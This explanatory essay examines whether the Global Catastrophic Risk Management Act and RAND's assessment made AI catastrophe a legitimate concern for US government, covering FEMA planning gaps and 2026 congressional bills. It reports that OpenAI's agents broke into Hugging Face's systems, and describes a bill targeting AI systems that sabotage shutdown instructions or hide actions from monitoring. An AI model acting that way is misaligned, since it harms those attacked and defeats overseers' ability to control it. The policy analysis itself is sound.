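RAND researchers later studied some questions the assessment had left aside. Somani and colleagues examined how to prepare for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* page also lists Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, from November 2025, about a year after the assessment called recovery inapplicable to AI.

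## What government did with the assessment and whether it made AI catastrophe a legitimate subject

An official who wants to study AI as a possible cause of catastrophe has been able to cite a federal law since December 2022 and, since October 2024, a chapter on AI in a report that DHS and FEMA requested. Whether the law and the report made AI catastrophe a legitimate subject for government depends on which of several meanings "legitimate" has, and each meaning requires different evidence.

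| Meaning of "legitimate" | What would show it |
|---|---|
| AI catastrophe has a place in law and official procedure | A statute that covers it, a report to Congress, a government plan, an exercise |
| Officials and legislators accept it as a serious subject | Bills, hearings and statements that treat it as a real possibility |
| Government prepares for it | Money, staff, tested plans, new powers to intervene |

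Officials may have become interested in AI for other reasons, so crediting the Act or RAND with any of this would also require evidence of a connection, such as a bill whose sponsors cite the assessment.

### The report to Congress

There seems to be no public record that the Secretary of Homeland Security sent Congress the statutory report, which was due in December 2023. The Secretary may have sent it privately, since the U.S. Code does not require the Secretary to publish it and Congress had dropped an early requirement that it be unclassified. An official could also have given the committees RAND's assessment with a covering letter, although the assessment lacked the estimate of cumulative risk and the comprehensive list of threats that Congress wanted.

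Even if delivered on time, the report might also not have reached some of the legislators most involved in AI policy. It goes only to the armed services committees of both chambers, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which oversees FEMA. The Senate Commerce Committee is not on the list, although its chairman, Ted Cruz, is one of the senators now promoting a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

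### The strategy and the exercise

The Act also requires a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, as an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. In April 2024 FEMA listed four of these plans, covering prevention, protection, mitigation, and response and recovery. By March 2025 FEMA had described seven annexes to the response and recovery plan, on food and agriculture, power outages, oil and chemicals, nuclear and radiological incidents, biological incidents, evacuation, and space weather. None is the general strategy Congress ordered, and none is about AI.

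FEMA did not present the seven annexes as a complete list, and it withholds some plans that contain sensitive information. So the strategy could exist in secret, but this is not very likely. The U.S. Code requires the strategy to cover campaigns to inform the public about response plans, as well as coordination with charities and local governments. Those parts would be useless if nobody outside the federal government knew about them. FEMA was also still writing annexes. Its *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025) is dated April 2025, about six months after RAND published the assessment.

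The existing annexes would help somewhat in a disaster involving AI. If someone used an AI system to black out a region, responders could start from the annex on power outages. They would have less guidance if several kinds of infrastructure failed together, as Congress told planners to assume.

There seems to be no record of the required exercise either, but it is not due until the annex exists. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2024), FEMA holds a major national exercise every two years, ending in a full-scale event with thousands of participants from all levels of government. An exercise under the Act would be part of the same national programme. The choice of scenario is a good sign of what officials take seriously. Around the time of the September 11 attacks, each exercise was about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. A national exercise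 on an AI disaster would be much better evidence that officials accept the subject as legitimate than a chapter in a report.

Congress also told the Secretary to recommend how the country should prepare to carry out the strategy and what additional powers federal agencies might need. The Secretary may include these recommendations in the report that follows the exercise, so they too can be delayed until after the annex is written. The missing annex therefore delays nearly everything in the Act that concerns preparation.

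The delay is probably better explained by the annex's lack of a deadline and funding than by FEMA's other work, since an overworked agency will usually deal first with duties that have deadlines. Still, the workload may be one reason. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) quotes a House subcommittee's count of 84 emergencies and major disasters for which FEMA provided assistance in 2023, and describes concerns about understaffing. The agency's future has also been in doubt since January 2025. President Trump has suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form, and a council he set up to review the agency issued its final report in May 2026. These later troubles cannot explain why the statutory report was already late at the end of 2023.

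The Trump administration's plans for FEMA also conflict with the Act. The administration wants states to take on more disaster preparedness and response, but the strategy must assume that state governments are overwhelmed or largely inoperable.

The main federal disaster law, the Stafford Act, lets the President declare a major disaster after a natural catastrophe, or after a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. An AI-enabled cyberattack that emptied bank accounts or disabled hospitals without causing any of these might not qualify, although the President could still declare an emergency or ask FEMA to coordinate the response outside the Act. FEMA coordinated responses outside the Act eleven times in 2022 and 2023. Its role in an AI disaster would therefore depend more on a presidential decision than on the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

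### Who has used the assessment

RAND announced the assessment in its newsletter as a new report by its own researchers, without mentioning Congress, the Act or DHS. Academic reviews of research on global catastrophic risk have since cited it, and a website of Argentina's defence university carries a copy of the recommendations, presented as RAND's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*. These uses show that people have read the assessment, but not that any government has acted on it.

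Several advocacy groups were already working on global catastrophic risk before RAND published its assessment, though such groups would have the most to gain from an official document that lists AI beside nuclear war. Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs donate to charity, gave $550,000 to help launch Global Shield, an international organization that campaigns for governments to prepare for global catastrophes. Global Shield held a policy summit with members of Congress in September 2024, a month before the assessment came out. The assessment therefore could not have encouraged the organizers, but the Act may have, since it showed that Congress was willing to legislate on the subject.

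The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) supported the bill before it became law. Its article *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* argued that an algorithm that can find a cure for drug-resistant bacteria might also help terrorists find strains that resist treatment, and that the government should prepare even for unlikely events. RAND took essentially the same view of AI, as an amplifier, about two years later.

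The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would be one of the organizations most likely to cite the assessment if it had become a standard reference. But the briefing book on AI and global risk that FAS published for policymakers in May 2026 cites neither the assessment nor the Act. Its notes do include a 2022 work on deepfakes by a RAND researcher, so FAS was not neglecting RAND's work in general. The briefing book accompanied *Converging Risks* (2026), a longer FAS report that was funded by the Future of Life Institute and drew on workshops attended by more than 300 people. The report's executive summary doesn't mention the Act or the assessment either.

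FAS nevertheless reached conclusions much like RAND's. It recommended policies that hold up in a range of possible futures, and more resilience for when prevention fails. It differed on evidence, arguing that waiting for definitive proof can itself be risky. It also advised policymakers to ask whether the evidence that would change their minds is likely to arrive in time, which RAND's recommendation to make plans when there is adequate evidence does not address. The similarities are weak evidence of influence, because analysts who face the same uncertainty often recommend flexible policies.

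The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion article by a university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers, is another sign of how little known the Act is. The student wrote that no emergency institutional mechanisms or social protocols existed for an AI crisis, and that California's and New York's AI safety laws came closest to dealing with the danger. The Act already required a strategy for civilian survival after a catastrophe of any kind, but the government has so little to show for it that the student's complaint is nearly right in practice.

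The clearest follow-up to the assessment has been at RAND itself. The team that produced it belonged to a disaster management programme in RAND's homeland security division, according to a passage that Pielke reproduced. Much of RAND's later work on AI comes from a different division, RAND Global and Emerging Risks, which has one centre for AI and security and another for the geopolitics of AGI. Willis and some of his co-authors continued to study AI, so the assessment may have influenced what they worked on. But RAND would have had good reasons to expand its AI research anyway, because the technology was advancing quickly and policymakers wanted to know more about it.

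### A report that both sides can quote

The assessment would be awkward to cite as authority that AI catastrophe deserves attention, because people who consider the subject science fiction can accurately cite it too. The report, written for DHS, lists AI beside nuclear war and pandemics and rates the risk as increasing, which helps the case for government action, but it also found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could happen within 30 years.

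RAND's list includes AI among hazards worth studying, but this does not imply that an AI catastrophe is as likely or as deadly as a nuclear war. The verdict on takeover applies to only one kind of AI catastrophe. In summarizing the assessment, RAND's newsletter said that the risk from AI appeared to be increasing by an uncertain amount, but it left out the takeover verdict.

Because of the same ambiguity, politicians on both sides could cite the report. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His supporters could cite RAND's 30-year verdict, though it doesn't justify the word "hoax". His opponents could point out that Willis and colleagues considered the likelihood of a takeover over 100 years unknowable and regarded AI's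 effects on other dangers as a serious concern. Such citations can make the debate better informed, but they are unlikely to settle whether AI catastrophe is a respectable subject.

### Official attention before October 2024

Governments had already discussed AI catastrophe at a high level before RAND published its assessment, so the assessment cannot have prompted those discussions.

| Date | Event |
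|---|---|
| December 2022 | The Act becomes law, covering "emerging technologies" |
| May 2023 | AI company leaders and researchers sign the statement on extinction |
| August 2023 | The UK government includes AI in its National Risk Register |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| November 2023 | Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration |
| October 2024 | RAND publishes the assessment |
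| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the executive order |
| July 2026 | The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face becomes public |

The extinction statement placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war seventeen months before RAND's assessment did. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which made it hard for legislators to dismiss the idea as a fringe concern, though some suspected the companies of exaggerating the power of their products.

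The Bletchley Declaration had more official standing than RAND's assessment. Its signatories, including the United States and China, formally agreed that the most advanced AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whereas RAND's assessment carries a disclaimer that its results may not reflect DHS policy. The executive order of October 2023 also gave DHS and other departments work on AI risks. Willis and colleagues discussed both documents in the AI chapter, so at least some of the influence went from government to RAND.

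The UK National Risk Register also places AI on an official list of dangers. The register describes emergencies that could seriously affect the United Kingdom, and planners use it to prepare. For acute risks such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, the government describes a reasonable worst case and plots it on a chart of likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually does damage or makes other emergencies worse, and did not plot it on the chart. It mentioned disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness as possible harms.

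The British and American documents both include AI, but neither gives it a likelihood, although both do for some other hazards. The British examples are well short of a global catastrophe, while RAND considered nuclear war and the loss of human control. A government can evidently list AI as a national risk without accepting that it could end civilization, so the listing is weak evidence of that belief.

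### Congress in 2026

The assessment, published in October 2024, does not seem to have persuaded Congress to take AI catastrophe seriously. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, from September 2026, describes "years of limited actions" followed by a sudden surge of proposals. The surge came after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

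| Proposal | What it would do | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July | Make large developers keep the ability to shut down their systems and obey emergency orders to do so | AI systems that escape control or threaten catastrophic harm |
| Frontier Act, introduced in July | Require audits and assessments of developers, and let the government suspend development | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
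| Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September | Have the government develop guidelines for finding, tracking and controlling AI agents | Agents that launch cyberattacks on their own |
| Bill by Senator Klobuchar, in preparation in September | Make developers test their models with government experts | Nuclear or biological threats that AI makes possible |
| Bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, announced in September | Permanently ban superintelligence | Systems able to dominate people |

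Only Klobuchar's bill focuses on the danger RAND emphasized, that AI will make familiar catastrophes more likely. The AI Kill Switch Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the proposed ban on superintelligence mostly concern losing control of AI systems, which Willis and colleagues called a thought exercise. This is a good reason to doubt that RAND's text shaped the agenda, because legislators who had relied on it would probably have written more about early-warning systems, pathogens and power grids.

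News accounts give another reason for the bills, the attack on Hugging Face. Varona (2026) reported in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* that the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the attack, and WLRN reported the same of the Stop Rogue AI Act's sponsors. Senator Josh Hawley is investigating the attack through a disaster management subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which approved the original version of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. The committee's interest in catastrophic risk therefore predates the attack, but the attack prompted this investigation.

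The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the kind of power that the 2022 Act withheld. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary could order a company to restrict, slow or shut down a system that, for example, sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from monitoring. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. Orders would have to be proportionate, so a company might only have to disable one ability or go back to an earlier version.

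RAND had listed the ability to roll back an AI system among its options for reducing risk, but this does not show that the sponsors took the idea from RAND, because software companies have long restored earlier versions of faulty programs. The choice of DHS also has a simpler explanation than the 2022 Act, since the Secretary would act through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects computer networks.

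The bill also defines an emergency as something much smaller than a global catastrophe. The government could intervene if unintended behaviour by an AI system caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The threshold that RAND borrowed for global catastrophic risk is a million times higher for deaths and 100,000 times higher for damage. The lower threshold makes sense for a shutdown power, because officials would want to stop an incident before it grew, but it also means that a legislator could support the bill without believing that AI threatens civilization.

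By 2026 there is better evidence that legislators take the subject seriously. Members of both parties have spoken about catastrophe or extinction, and Cruz called the matter "scary stuff". But acceptance is far from complete. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the President rejected the takeover claim outright. Hindustan Times reported little indication that Congress would pass any of the bills, so most of this acceptance has not yet led to funding, powers or plans.

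Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the same newspaper that most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher before. He was surely exaggerating, but his remark suggests that few of them had absorbed RAND's long report, published almost two years earlier.

### The Act's effect and RAND's

The Act made the Secretary legally responsible for assessing threats, including accidental ones, from emerging technologies, and it led DHS and FEMA to ask for RAND's study. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on his first day in office, but only Congress can repeal the Act, which remains in force and requires another report by December 2033. AI catastrophe therefore has a secure place in law, even though Congress did not name AI and the officials responsible seem to have done little that the public can see.

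RAND's text had a smaller effect. It used the term "artificial intelligence" where Congress had written "emerging technologies", and gave officials an accessible comparison of AI with hazards they already plan for. A civil servant who proposed an exercise on AI could cite it to show that the idea was not eccentric. Such uses may leave no public trace, so the report could have had some influence without being cited. But a lack of citations makes a large influence unlikely, because people who rely on a government-sponsored report to win an argument usually have good reason to mention it.

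Events explain the growth of official concern better than the Act or the assessment does. The statement by AI company leaders and the Bletchley summit came before the assessment, and concern in Congress rose most sharply after an attack by AI agents. The two documents may have made it easier for some officials to respond, but nobody has shown that the response would have been different without them.

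Any member of the four committees could easily remove some of the uncertainty by asking the Secretary whether DHS ever sent the statutory report, who is writing the annex, and when it will be ready.
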